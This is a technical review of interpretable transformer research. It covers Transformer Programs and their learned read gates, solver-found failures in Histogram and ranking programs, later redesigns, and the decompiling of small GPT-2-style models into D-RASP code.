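Friedman and colleagues do not give $M$ for the programs in the count, but in their main experiments they tried two and four MLPs per layer. With $M = 4$, there are 2, 10 and 18 categorical variables. If every gate picked one of them at random, with equal probability, the average numbers out of 24 heads would be:

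| Layer | Tokens | Positions | Earlier heads | Earlier MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

Random gates would thus read earlier outputs about 80% of the time in the second layer and 89% in the third. Friedman and colleagues report that categorical heads in higher layers are more likely to take their values from earlier heads. The observed numbers are 9 in the second layer and 14 in the third, compared with 9.6 and 10.7 for random gates. With $M = 2$, random gates would average 12 and 13.7. The number does increase with depth, but training need not have favoured earlier heads to produce that increase.

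For their values, numerical heads in the trained programs also read earlier numerical heads about as often as random gates would. They do so 20 times in the second layer and 19 times in the third, compared with about 19 and 21 times for random gates.

Categorical heads use positions as keys far more often than they would by chance. The trained programs do so 20 times in the second layer and 13 times in the third, while random gates would average 2.4 and 1.3, or 3 and 1.7 with $M = 2$. Tokens are also more common as values than they would be by chance, at 10 and 6 heads against 2.4 and 1.3, while keys from earlier heads are much rarer. The categorical heads seem biased toward using positions to find information and tokens as the information to retrieve, even when many other variables are available.

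One possible reason is that tokens and positions stay the same throughout training, while the outputs of earlier components change as those components learn, so heads in higher layers may come to rely on the more stable inputs. Stability alone does not explain why only one categorical head in the second layer uses tokens as its key, since tokens are as stable as positions. Each position also occurs only once, so a match is never ambiguous. Several of the tasks also favour positions, because reversing, sorting and ranking tokens by frequency all require a program to put a particular token in a particular place. We can't tell these explanations apart from the count alone.

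The queries of numerical heads look much more like random choices. In the second layer, they split 0, 4, 9 and 11 across the four kinds of variable, where random gates would average 2.4, 2.4, 9.6 and 9.6. Even the first layer's 15 positional queries are weak evidence of a preference, because 24 fair coin tosses would produce at least 15 tails about 15% of the time. But in the higher layers, the keys of numerical heads read tokens more often than chance would predict.

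Equal probabilities are a crude baseline. Heads in the same program are also trained together, so 24 heads from six programs provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would. A difference as large as 20 against 2.4 is still meaningful despite these problems, but one such as 14 against 10.7 may not be.

### Two circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components that do one job. In a Dyck-2 program, Friedman and colleagues found a circuit that detects mismatched neighbours such as `(}`. It consists of a previous-token head, an MLP and a second-layer head. The string `({)}()`, for example, becomes invalid at its third bracket, which is at position 3 because the start marker is at position 0.

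| Position | Token | First head copies | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | start | 7 |
| 2 | { | ( | 7 |
| 3 | ) | { | 13 |
| 4 | } | ) | 4 |
| 5 | ( | } | 0 |
| 6 | ) | ( | 0 |

The first head matches positions with positions, and the MLP labels a mismatched pair 13. The second-layer head reads positions as its query and the MLP's output as both its key and its value. At positions 4, 5 and 6, it attends to the nearest 13, which is at position 3, and copies it. Position 6 completes a correct pair, so its connection to the earlier error comes from the copied 13.

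The second-layer head has a positional query but hardly uses it. At 15 of the 16 possible positions, it searches for the same label, 13. At position 3, it searches for label 4, which the MLP mostly gives to a closing bracket that directly follows another. (Two closing brackets among the first three tokens always make a string invalid, so this exception may be a heuristic.) A head that always searches for one label must still read some variable as its query, and almost any would do. Some of the positional queries in the profile may be like this, so they are weaker evidence that these heads use position than the positional keys are.

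The circuit misses mismatches between brackets that aren't next to each other. In `({}}`, the last bracket should close the first but is the wrong type. No two neighbouring brackets are mismatched, so the MLP never outputs 13, and other components have to catch the error. But about nine in ten random strings of the maximum length contain at least one neighbouring mismatch, so the circuit can still catch many invalid strings.

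Friedman and colleagues found a second circuit by stepping through a sorting program in a Python debugger. In this circuit, a second-layer head reads the output of a first-layer head as its value, with no MLP in between. The two heads carry a token from an early position to later ones, and a token from a late position to earlier ones. This gives each position some information about the far end of the sequence, which the program needs to determine which token belongs at that position after sorting.

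Copying in two steps achieves more than copying in one only if the choice of position depends on the tokens in at least one of the two heads. If both heads match positions with positions, a single head could do the same, because a predicate matrix can map any position to any other. For example, if the first head copies information from position 2 to position 6 and the second copies it from position 6, a single head could have copied it directly from position 2. Many first-layer heads in the profile match positions with positions, so some of the connections between heads in higher layers may pass on information that one head could have fetched directly.

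Neither circuit comes from the counted programs. The sorting program has two layers with four heads each. The Dyck-2 head reads an MLP output as its key, which none of the 24 second-layer categorical heads in the profile does. The circuits show what these kinds of connections can do, but the profile can't show whether the counted programs use them the same way.

### Removing the numerical variables

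When Friedman and colleagues removed the numerical variables, accuracy fell to 55.89% on Double Histogram, but the best Histogram program still scored 83.20%. A program could get most Histogram answers right without counts by detecting whether each token occurs more than once. A categorical head makes this possible because it selects its own position only when no other position matches. Suppose a head reads tokens as query and key, and positions as its value. For the input [1, 5, 1, 2], numbered from position 0 and without a start marker, it returns [2, 1, 0, 3]. An MLP can compare these with the actual positions, [0, 1, 2, 3]. They agree for the 5 and the 2, which occur once, and disagree for the two 1s. Telling two occurrences from three takes more components, but in short random sequences most tokens occur only once or twice. Friedman and colleagues do not describe how their categorical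 program solves the task, so it may work differently.

Accuracy on the two bracket tasks stayed above 99%, probably helped by how Friedman and colleagues generated the data. About half the strings consist entirely of random brackets, and about half of those begin with a closing bracket. A string that begins this way is invalid at every position, so a program can label all of it correctly from the first bracket alone. The other half of the strings begin with a valid sequence, followed by random brackets if there is room, and are harder to label. They are still short enough for a program to combine tokens fetched from particular positions, as the Dyck-2 circuit does with neighbouring brackets.

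Reverse and Sort did not need numerical variables either. Only one of the seven tasks is missing from the profile, so at least three of its six programs must come from these two tasks and the two bracket tasks. At least half the numerical heads at every layer therefore belong to programs for tasks that other programs solve equally well without any. A trained program may still rely on heads that its task doesn't require, but the fact that these tasks can be solved without numerical heads may help explain why the queries of those heads look so random. If a head's output has little effect on the answer, training will do little to move its gates towards any particular variable.

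### Reads that may not affect the answer

Every gate must contain a 1, so each head counts equally in the profile even if nothing uses its output. The programs probably contain many of these unused heads. The best Histogram program has one layer with four heads and makes no errors on the test set, while any Histogram program in the count would have three layers and 24 heads. For sorting, the best program without numerical variables has two heads per layer, six in all, and did slightly better than the best program in the main search, which had 24.

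Surplus heads could distort the profile in two ways. If training leaves their gates close to their initial values, they make the profile look more random than the part of the program that produces the answer. They may also settle on reading positions early in training and never change, which would exaggerate the role of positions.

Pooling the tasks hides other differences. In the third layer, 13 of the 24 categorical heads have positional keys. All six programs could have about two each, or three programs could have four each and another could have one. Friedman and colleagues do not break the numbers down by task, so we can't tell from the profile whether programs for counting differ from programs for reordering.

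The profile also doesn't show how much two programs for the same task differ. In the main experiments, Friedman and colleagues kept only the best of five training runs for each model. If they chose the programs for the count in the same way, the profile covers only the best runs, and the other four may have reached similar accuracy with different connections.

Researchers can test which heads matter by disabling one at a time in the extracted code and measuring how many answers change. Friedman and colleagues have released the best program for each task as a Python file with a function that takes a list of tokens and returns the predicted labels. They have also released a second set of programs that use only categorical variables. Some of the released programs differ in shape from those counted in the published profile, so the test would not directly correct that profile, but researchers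 could use it to build a new one that counts only heads that affect the answers.

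## Tests and redesigns of the learned programs

The read gates of a Transformer Program show which inputs it learned to read, but a better program for the same task may need different inputs. Friedman and colleagues studied this on the Reverse task, with a vocabulary size and maximum length of 16. Training had failed to find the short handwritten solution at this size, so they set parts of that solution by hand and trained the rest.

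### Setting gates and predicates by hand

The handwritten solution uses one head to locate the end-of-sequence marker, an MLP to subtract positions and a second head to fetch the token. Friedman and colleagues could start five parts at their correct values: each head's read gates, each head's predicate matrix, and the MLP's read gates. The MLP's internal weights and the classifier always started at random. The researchers trained each version three times and measured the percentage of correct tokens.

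| Parts that started at random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| First head's read gates | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| First head's predicate | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| MLP's read gates | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Second head's read gates | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 |

The MLP learned which inputs to read and how to subtract, but the heads mostly failed to learn which inputs to read. Friedman and colleagues conclude that a single random part in either attention layer makes training fail. However, runs with a random predicate in the first head did nearly as well as runs with every part set. That predicate may be easier to learn because all its rows should match the same key, the end-of-sequence marker, while the second head's predicate needs a different key for every query.

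The read gates are hard to learn even when there are few options. The first head has three gates and two variables to choose from, so there are only eight combinations. Training still ended with less than half the tokens correct, even though the rest of the attention solution was in place. Friedman and colleagues suggest that heads get stuck in local minima, where no small change improves the predictions. When the second head's gates started at random, the programs did worse than those with nothing set by hand, so the correct parts didn't help when the head read the wrong variables.

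This experiment covered one task at one size, with three runs per version, but it gives a reason to interpret the input profile carefully. Positional keys may be common partly because they are easy to learn, and a perfect program may still need a variable that few heads read.

### Correct tokens and correct answers

Even when a head reads the right inputs, the rest of the program can misuse its output. Lee and colleagues looked for such failures in 2,160 trained models, covering nine tasks, 48 model sizes and five random starting points for each size. The models had one to four layers, with up to 16 heads and eight MLPs per layer. Seven of the tasks were the RASP tasks. The other two, addition and addition with hints, came from *Learning Transformer Programs even better* (Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, 2024), a reproduction of the original work.

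In the addition tasks, each number has one or two digits. The hints are letters placed before the digits, starting from "a" at the left of each number. In 9 + 99, "a" marks the units of the first number and the tens of the second, so the hints don't line up decimal places. Lee and colleagues also corrected two faults in the data generator they inherited. It had treated a whole answer as one token and limited the second number to a single digit. Their addition scores therefore can't be compared directly with those from the reproduction.

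Lee and colleagues report token accuracy and sequence accuracy for one selected model per task. Sequence accuracy counts an answer only if every scored token is correct. The original study calls the frequency ranking task Most-Freq.

| Task | Sequence accuracy (%) | Token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.96 |
| Dyck-1 | 98.60 | 99.89 |
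| Double Histogram | 97.45 | 98.41 |
| Dyck-2 | 95.75 | 99.35 |
| Addition with hints | 39.66 | 91.52 |
| Frequency ranking | 16.45 | 82.89 |
| Addition | 2.73 | 75.12 |

The gap between the token and answer scores depends on how the errors are distributed across answers. In Double Histogram, 1.6% of tokens and only 2.6% of answers are wrong, so a wrong answer tends to contain several wrong tokens. In frequency ranking, about one token in six is wrong, and these errors are spread across five out of six answers.

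These models were selected, and runs from other starting points often did much worse. Sequence accuracy on Double Histogram ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across five runs. On addition, three of the five runs got no answer completely right.

A program can score perfectly on a random test set and still be incorrect. Lee and colleagues looked for wrong answers with a solver, a tool that searches for an input meeting a set of logical conditions. They accepted a failure only if the extracted Python code also gave the wrong answer. The two programs with perfect scores, for Histogram and Sort, each failed on at least one input of a length and vocabulary allowed in training.

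### A program that counts to seven and answers six

The Histogram program fails on an input of seven 4s. One of its numerical heads reads tokens as query and key and `ones` as its value, as counting requires, and it returns seven at every position. But the program outputs six each time because its classifier has only the labels one to six. Those labels come from the training examples, none of which contained the same token seven times. Only six of the 279,936 possible inputs of length seven repeat a single token throughout.

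This head's read gates and its predicate for the token 4 are correct. Someone who inspected only the head would rightly conclude that it counts, but would miss the error, which arises in the classifier.

Lee and colleagues also found errors that the missing label does not explain. They tested another Histogram model of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42: all six inputs with seven equal values, and 36 of the 216 inputs in which some value occurs six times, even though the label six was available. A random test could easily miss these failures, since 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the full set would include none of them more than three-quarters of the time.

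To repair the program, Lee and colleagues changed the training data so that 45% of the examples contained many copies of one value, then retrained the whole model from five starting points. All five new models correctly answered all 335,922 inputs of up to seven values. This is much stronger evidence than a sampled test, but it doesn't cover longer inputs.

They also traced how one retrained model reaches the answer seven. The head that counts tokens again returns seven, but its contribution makes the wrong answer more likely, adding 8.8 to the classifier's score for six and subtracting 7.0 from its score for seven. A later numerical head adds up the counts at all seven matching positions and gets 49, which raises the score for six by 102.8 and the score for seven by 192.6. After the classifier adds the remaining contributions, seven scores 67.8 and six scores 54.4. The first head's direct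 contribution therefore works against the correct answer on this input, although the head's inputs suggest that it supplies the answer directly.

The same kind of repair did not work for sorting. The selected program sorted six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s, so Lee and colleagues again added examples with many repeated values. Five baseline models had failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs. With 45% of the new examples, the average rose to 47.8, and with 30% it rose to 229.8. They suspected these examples were displacing more varied ones. A mixture that kept the ordinary examples produced one model without errors, but only after about 30 exploratory training runs. The other four models trained on that mixture each failed on between one and 68 inputs.

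Addition improved more, with sequence accuracy rising from 2.73% to 58.48% after Lee and colleagues changed how often numbers of each length appeared and used more examples. A later version with more heads reached 76.30%. With hints, the final score was 84.22%. The selected addition program still gave 31 for 19 + 22, dropping the carry.

### A correct count that leads to a wrong answer

The frequency ranking task is to list each distinct token once, from most to least frequent, with ties going to the token that appears first. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the correct output is [4, 3, 1], but the best baseline program outputs [4, 4, 1].

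Lee and colleagues traced the error at the second position to the output of a first-layer numerical head. The head's query is a position and its key is a token, the combination that at least six first-layer heads in the input profile must use. At positions 1 and 2, the head counts the 4s in the input and correctly returns four. The error arises when the classifier adds the weighted count to each answer's score.

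They later trained another program on more examples, with more ties. It answers [4, 1, 1], and again a correct count contributes to the error. This time, the numerical head reads tokens as both query and key. The token at position 2 is a 3, so the head counts the 3s and returns two. The table shows both programs' scores for the second position, where the correct answer is 3.

| Contribution to the score | First program: answer 3 | First program: answer 4 | Second program: answer 3 | Second program: answer 1 |
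|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| The count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | +2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In the first program, the correct answer leads by only 0.097 before the count is included. The input contains four 4s, and each one lowers the score for 3 by 2.146, or 8.584 in total, but lowers the score for 4 by only 0.361. If everything else stayed the same, a single 4 would be enough to reverse the order.

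The classifier applies the same weights at every position. The head delivers the same count to positions 1 and 2, so it shifts the scores in the same way at both and cannot help determine whether 4 belongs first or second. Some other component has to make that distinction, and on this input none does so strongly enough.

In the second program, the correct answer leads by 5.5 points before the count reverses that lead. The wrong answer 1 then wins by only 0.005 points over 4, which is also wrong.

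These calculations explain the final choice but not the whole program. Each program has 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code. The same count may also affect later components, whose contributions are part of the first row. To measure the head's full effect, researchers would have to change its output and rerun the rest of the program. Lee and colleagues did not recover the complete ranking algorithm.

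Training may not fully explain the failures on this task. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct two-layer program by hand, but its last step looks up the answer in a table indexed by all the counts and first positions at once. The table grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the sequence length and $V$ the number of distinct values, so it has about 262,000 entries for $N = 8$ and $V = 6$. An MLP that reads only two variables could not hold such a table. The handwritten program therefore doesn't show that the trained models could have represented a solution, though a correct program with smaller components may exist.

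### Accuracy lost when the choices harden

A program can lose much of its accuracy when hardening its gates removes the blends of variables that later components relied on. At one training checkpoint, a soft addition model got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program Lee and colleagues extracted from it got only 14.16% right. Continuing training while lowering the temperature worked better, but the final model still reached only 56.12%.

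The same happened on Double Histogram after a change to the training data. All five models scored above 99.89% while their choices were soft, but the final programs scored 32.01%, 92.10%, 77.28%, 96.90% and 100%. Soft models can therefore find nearly perfect solutions that lose accuracy when each choice is converted to a single input. The final program's gates specify its computation exactly, but they may be a poor guide to how the soft model solved the task.

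### Adding scores and positions

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve both the training and the heads. For training, they gradually replaced the softmax with Sparsemax, which can give unlikely options a weight of exactly zero. The other two changes affect what the heads read and return.

Their categorical heads combine the usual predicate with a continuous score for each pair of query and key:

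$$A_i = g\,A_i^{\text{cat}} + (1-g)\,A_i^{\text{score}}.$$

Here $A_i^{\text{cat}}$ is the attention from the predicate, $A_i^{\text{score}}$ is the attention from the scores, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. A small network sets $g$ based on how much the predicate's attention differs from a reference pattern. During training, this pattern changes from uniform attention to attention on a single position. When $g$ is below 1, the scores also affect where the head attends. The code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print for two Double Histogram heads contains only the predicates, so it does not show how the scores and $g$ affect the result.

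Numerical heads still compare categories and add up quantities, but the quantities now include information about position. Suppose position $j$ adds an offset $p_j$ to its value. In [1, 5, 1, 2], a head that looks for the token 1 and reads `ones` no longer gets 2. It gets

$$(1 + p_0) + (1 + p_2) = 2 + p_0 + p_2.$$

The result depends on both the number of matches and their positions, so the head can distinguish inputs that have the same number of matches in different places. But its output may not be a whole number, so later MLPs no longer have a short list of possible inputs and are harder to tabulate.

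Lai-Dang and colleagues report large gains on Double Histogram and a smaller gain on frequency ranking. On the other RASP tasks, the two designs differ by at most 0.25 percentage points. The table lists the gains alongside other token accuracies for the same tasks.

| Design and year of the experiment | Double Histogram (%) | Frequency ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, 2023 | 98.40 | 75.69 |
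| Original design, 2025 | 66.78 | 76.44 |
| Adaptive design, 2025 | 91.81 | 80.80 |
| Original design, 2026, mean of five runs | – | 81.78 |
| Adaptive design, 2026, mean of five runs | – | 64.98 |

The gain on Double Histogram depends on an unusually low baseline. The adaptive program scores 25 points higher than the 2025 version of the original design, but lower than the score Friedman and colleagues reported two years earlier.

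Lee and colleagues produced the 2026 results by reimplementing all three changes in models with four layers and 16 heads per layer. Each of their five adaptive models scored below all five ordinary ones. This isn't an exact replication of the 2025 experiments, because the models were larger and the data were different, but it suggests that the improvement is fragile. The 2025 ablations also give little support to the positional change by itself, which scored 76.26% on frequency ranking, compared with 76.44% for the model with no changes.

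The adaptive programs are often much shorter. For classifying questions, the code shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. Lai-Dang and colleagues also point to a second-layer head in Double Histogram. In the original design, it reads positions as both query and key, but in theirs, its query is an earlier head's output. They take this as a sign of more hierarchical logic. The comparison is weak because heads in separately trained programs have no natural counterparts and their numbering is arbitrary. Showing that the new design changes what heads tend to read would require an input profile over many runs.

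### Heads that fetch a single number

The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the original design. It uses ordinary numbers instead of categorical variables. Its residual stream is a list that begins with the input, and each component appends one number. If the input contains a 5, the network receives the quantity 5, so replacing the digits with arbitrary letters would change the task.

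A head in this model still uses read gates to choose a query, a key and a value, but all three are numbers. To compare the query with the keys, the head turns them into vectors. It divides the range of possible numbers into intervals, with a learned vector at each boundary, and represents a number as a blend of the vectors at the two nearest boundaries. The score for each key is the dot product of its vector with the query's vector, plus a learned bias for the distance between their positions. Hard attention selects one position, and the head copies the value from there unchanged.

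Zhang and colleagues call this "numerical attention", but it does no arithmetic. It is closer to the categorical head of a Transformer Program, which also fetches one value, than to the numerical head, which adds up many values.

| Type of head | What it compares | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical, Transformer Program | Categories | One copied category |
| Numerical, Transformer Program | Categories | The sum of a quantity over all matches |
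| Numerical, Adaptive Transformer Program | Categories | A sum that also depends on the positions of the matches |
| Numerical, Discrete Transformer | Numbers and relative positions | One copied number |

MLPs do most of the arithmetic. Each usually reads two numbers and produces one, and a final linear step combines the results. For the parity of two neighbouring bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, the learned program simplifies to

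$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

A head fetches the previous bit, $x_{t-1}$, and an MLP computes its product with the current bit. If both bits are 1, their sum minus twice their product is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.

The code is less direct than in a Transformer Program. Zhang and colleagues identify each head by testing whether it attends to a fixed distance or to the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For the MLPs, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They did poorly on two, with accuracies of 0.67 on `div_3` and 0.02 on `magnetic`. The benchmark leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search cannot express.

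Some heads fit neither pattern. Zhang and colleagues traced the connections and found that these heads did not affect the final programs. In one task, no later component used the unmatched head's output. Other heads duplicate each other. In a program that adds the current and previous numbers, two heads fetch the previous number, but the final step gives one a weight of 1.00 and the other 0.01. When Zhang and colleagues penalized unnecessary weights in larger models, the code for this task shrank from 78 lines to 22 with almost no loss of accuracy. An input profile that counted every head equally would include these unused and duplicate heads, and the profile of Transformer Programs may also include such heads.

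The profile would also look different because the two designs can handle position differently. In a Transformer Program, a previous-token head reads `positions` as its query and key. In the Discrete Transformer, a head with the same attention pattern can get the distance from its built-in bias, whatever numbers its gates select. Researchers who counted only the gates would record no positional input for that head, although it depends entirely on position.

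The other components also affect what a head does. To return the larger of the current and previous numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally uses a head that selects by distance to fetch $x_{t-1}$, and an MLP to compare it with $x_t$. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the model instead learned to use a head that selects by content, attending directly to the larger number and copying it.

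## Recovering variables from ordinary small transformers

Friedman and colleagues made Transformer Programs readable by restricting them before training. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead train small transformers with GPT-2's design in the usual way, then translate the finished models into code. Tracr could already turn a RASP program into a transformer, but researchers had no way to extract such a program from a trained transformer, according to Bakalova's (2026) article of the same title.

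The extracted programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a variant of RASP in which attention uses softmax instead of yes-or-no choices. Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole model as a D-RASP program, which is usually far too long to read. They then remove as much of it as they can while keeping its outputs nearly the same.

### Splitting the first layer

A D-RASP program starts with the variables `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors for the token and its position. It has four main operations. A `select` line scores pairs of positions, and an `aggregate` line applies a softmax to those scores and uses the resulting weights to average a variable across positions. An `element_wise_op` line corresponds to an MLP, and a `project` line turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

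An ordinary transformer adds its token and position embeddings together, so its heads never receive them separately. But addition is easy to undo on paper. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be the one-hot vectors for the token and position at place $i$, and let $E$ and $P$ be the two embedding matrices. The residual stream then starts as

$$y_i = E t_i + P p_i .$$

A head scores the query at $i$ against the key at $j$ by computing $y_i^{\top} M y_j$, where $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms:

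$$S_{ij} = \underbrace{t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}ME)\,t_j}_{\text{token, token}} + \underbrace{t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}MP)\,p_j}_{\text{token, position}} + \underbrace{p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}ME)\,t_j}_{\text{position, token}} + \underbrace{p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}MP)\,p_j}_{\text{position, position}}$$

The labels name the query first and the key second. Since all the vectors are one-hot, each term is one entry in a table, which is like a predicate matrix but with arbitrary real numbers instead of zeros and ones. In the sequence [1, 5, 1, 2], for example, the score from position 2 to position 0 is the sum of four entries: token 1 with token 1, token 1 with position 0, position 2 with token 1, and position 2 with position 0.

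A previous-token head needs only the table that compares positions with positions, and a head that finds other copies of the current token needs only the table that compares tokens with tokens. A trained head normally has nonzero numbers in all four tables. The softmax exponentiates the sum of the four tables' terms, so their effects on the attention weight multiply, and a strong preference for a position can outweigh a token match.

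The head's output splits in the same way. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $V$ combines the value and output matrices, the head writes

$$V\sum_j A_{ij}\,y_j = VE\sum_j A_{ij}\,t_j + VP\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j .$$

Each head therefore carries two variables, an average of token vectors and an average of position vectors, both computed with the same attention weights. With $H$ heads, the first layer adds $2H$ variables to the original two, and the MLP adds one more, for a total of $2 + 2H + 1$, or 11 with four heads. Huang and colleagues prove by induction that the same construction works at every layer, so the residual stream is always a linear combination of the program's variables.

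The variables record where their information came from. The input profile of Transformer Programs puts all outputs of earlier heads in one category, whereas D-RASP separates the token an earlier head carried from the position it carried.

### Millions of lines from four layers

A second-layer head can compare any of these variables with any other, so $v$ variables produce $v^2$ score terms per head. The head also carries all $v$ variables forward. MLPs increase the total further, because Huang and colleagues try to split each MLP into a sum of smaller, more interpretable MLPs with one input variable each. The table shows the growth for a model with four heads per layer.

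| Layer | Variables at the start | `select` lines | `aggregate` lines | MLP lines | Variables at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Every variable at the end also needs a `project` line, and two more lines add a bias and produce the prediction. A one-layer model therefore takes 56 lines, and a four-layer model takes 16,201,616, nearly all of which are `select` lines. Without splitting the MLPs, the same rule gives 38 lines for the one-layer model and 331,700 for the four-layer model.

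The number of lines in a D-RASP program depends on the number of layers and heads but not on the width of the residual stream. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed a separate formula for every residual stream dimension, and those dimensions rarely mean anything on their own. In D-RASP, the dimensions of most variables correspond to tokens or positions, so a person can read the tables directly.

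### Removing what the model can do without

The split into separate terms works only if every operation between the embeddings and the scores is linear. Layer normalization breaks this rule because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on everything in the vector. Huang and colleagues replace this division with multiplication by a constant $\gamma'$:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta .$$

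The linear layer norm assumption is that this swap barely changes the model's outputs. The assumption holds for some models and fails for others, and the translation is exact only if it holds. The constants are fitted during pruning, the stage that removes unnecessary parts of the program.

Pruning starts with the connections between components, because deleting one connection removes every path that runs through it and avoids writing out millions of lines. Each connection gets a trainable gate, which mixes the sending component's real output with a learned constant. If the gate closes completely, only the constant gets through, and it is the same for every input and position. Training balances two goals:

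$$\text{loss} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned}) + \lambda \sum_e \theta_e .$$

The first term measures how much the pruned model's predictions differ from the original's. In the second, $\theta_e$ is the probability of keeping connection $e$, so the sum is the expected number of connections kept. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that may match the original less closely. These gates act on an already trained model and may leave a head with several inputs, unlike the read gates of a Transformer Program, which are part of the model from the start of training.

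Huang and colleagues then expand the remaining connections into paths and prune again. Finally, they prune the separate terms of the attention scores. If they replace the key in one of these terms with a constant, the term adds the same amount to every position's score, and the softmax cancels it out. If they replace the query with a constant, the term can still give some keys higher scores than others, but these differences are the same for every query position. D-RASP therefore includes `select` lines that read only a key.

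A short program may still contain large tables of learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace these with simple patterns from a library, such as "key equals query" or "key equals query minus one". For MLPs, the library includes functions that return the input unchanged or return a one-hot vector marking its largest entry. When no pattern fits, they push the numbers in a table towards zero and whole numbers, or examine an MLP's outputs on sample inputs. Library patterns replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs, so people still had to interpret most of the remaining tables and functions.

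The main test of a program is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same predictions as the original model at every scored position. Huang and colleagues require at least 90% and choose the shortest program that meets this threshold. This is stricter than matching 90% of individual tokens, but the program can still differ from the model on up to one input in ten. Match accuracy measures agreement with the model, including its mistakes, rather than correctness.

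### Three extracted programs

In the unique copying task, the model receives a list without repeated tokens, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, and must write it out again. The full sequence is a start marker, the list, a separator, the list again and an end marker. The extracted program uses two heads, one in each of the model's two layers.

Together the two heads form an induction mechanism, and they read the same kinds of variables as the heads in the induction program that Friedman and colleagues extracted. The first-layer head uses positions as query and key and tokens as value, while the second-layer head uses tokens as query, the first head's output as key and tokens as value. Once the model has written 14, the second head finds the 23 that followed 14 in the original list and copies it. When the model reaches the last token of the list, no item is left to copy, and a bias in favour of the end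 marker stops the output. The program also has a special rule for retrieving the first list item at the separator.

Nothing constrained the heads in this model to read one variable at a time, so this program is stronger evidence that training can produce heads that do so without that constraint. The program matched the model on 94% of inputs.

In the most-frequent-token task, the model must return the commonest letter in a string. The program contains one head with no `select` line at all. Its attention is uniform, so it reads nothing as query or key, and its value is the token. For the letters o, b, r, o, with a start marker before them and a separator after them, the head averages six one-hot vectors at the separator:

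$$\text{o}: \tfrac{2}{6}, \quad \text{b}: \tfrac{1}{6}, \quad \text{r}: \tfrac{1}{6}, \quad \text{start}: \tfrac{1}{6}, \quad \text{separator}: \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

A `project` line ignores the two markers and turns each letter's share into its output score, so the program returns o. Huang and colleagues obtained equivalent three-line programs from a one-layer model and from the four-layer model with more than 16 million lines. The task is easier than the frequency ranking task on which Transformer Programs did poorly, because it requires only the top letter.

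The bracket program checks strings of one bracket type with at most four open at once. The letter a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. At each step, the model must indicate which symbols may come next. Its only head again attends uniformly and reads tokens as its value, and it delivers the shares of a, b and the start marker. An MLP then applies three tests to these shares:

$$f_a - f_b < 4f_{\text{start}}, \qquad f_a > f_b, \qquad f_a = f_b .$$

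If the first inequality holds, another bracket may open. If a's share exceeds b's, a bracket may close, and if the shares are equal, the string may end.

The start marker occurs once, so its share is 1 divided by the number of tokens so far, which the MLP can use as a unit of measurement. After a, a, a, b, the shares are 3/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/5 for the marker. The difference between a and b is 2/5, twice the marker's share, so two brackets are open. After a, a, a, a, the difference is 4/5, four times the marker's share, so no more brackets may open.

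No function in their library matched the MLP, so Huang and colleagues inferred these tests from its outputs on sample inputs. Their description of the MLP is therefore an interpretation, unlike that of the head, which comes directly from the program. The whole program matched the model on 99% of inputs.

### Heads that read names and deliver quantities

The heads for finding the most frequent token and the heads for checking brackets both read token identity and output quantities, so they are neither categorical nor numerical in the Transformer Program sense.

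The reason is that softmax attention averages one-hot vectors. The part of the result that belongs to a token $\sigma$ is

$$\left(\sum_j A_{ij}\,t_j\right)_{\!\sigma} = \sum_{j:\,x_j=\sigma} A_{ij},$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$. This is the total attention on all copies of $\sigma$. If the attention falls on a single position, the result is a one-hot vector and names a token. If the attention is uniform, the result is a list of frequencies. The value is `token` in both cases, so knowing which variable a head reads isn't enough to tell whether it delivers a category or a quantity.

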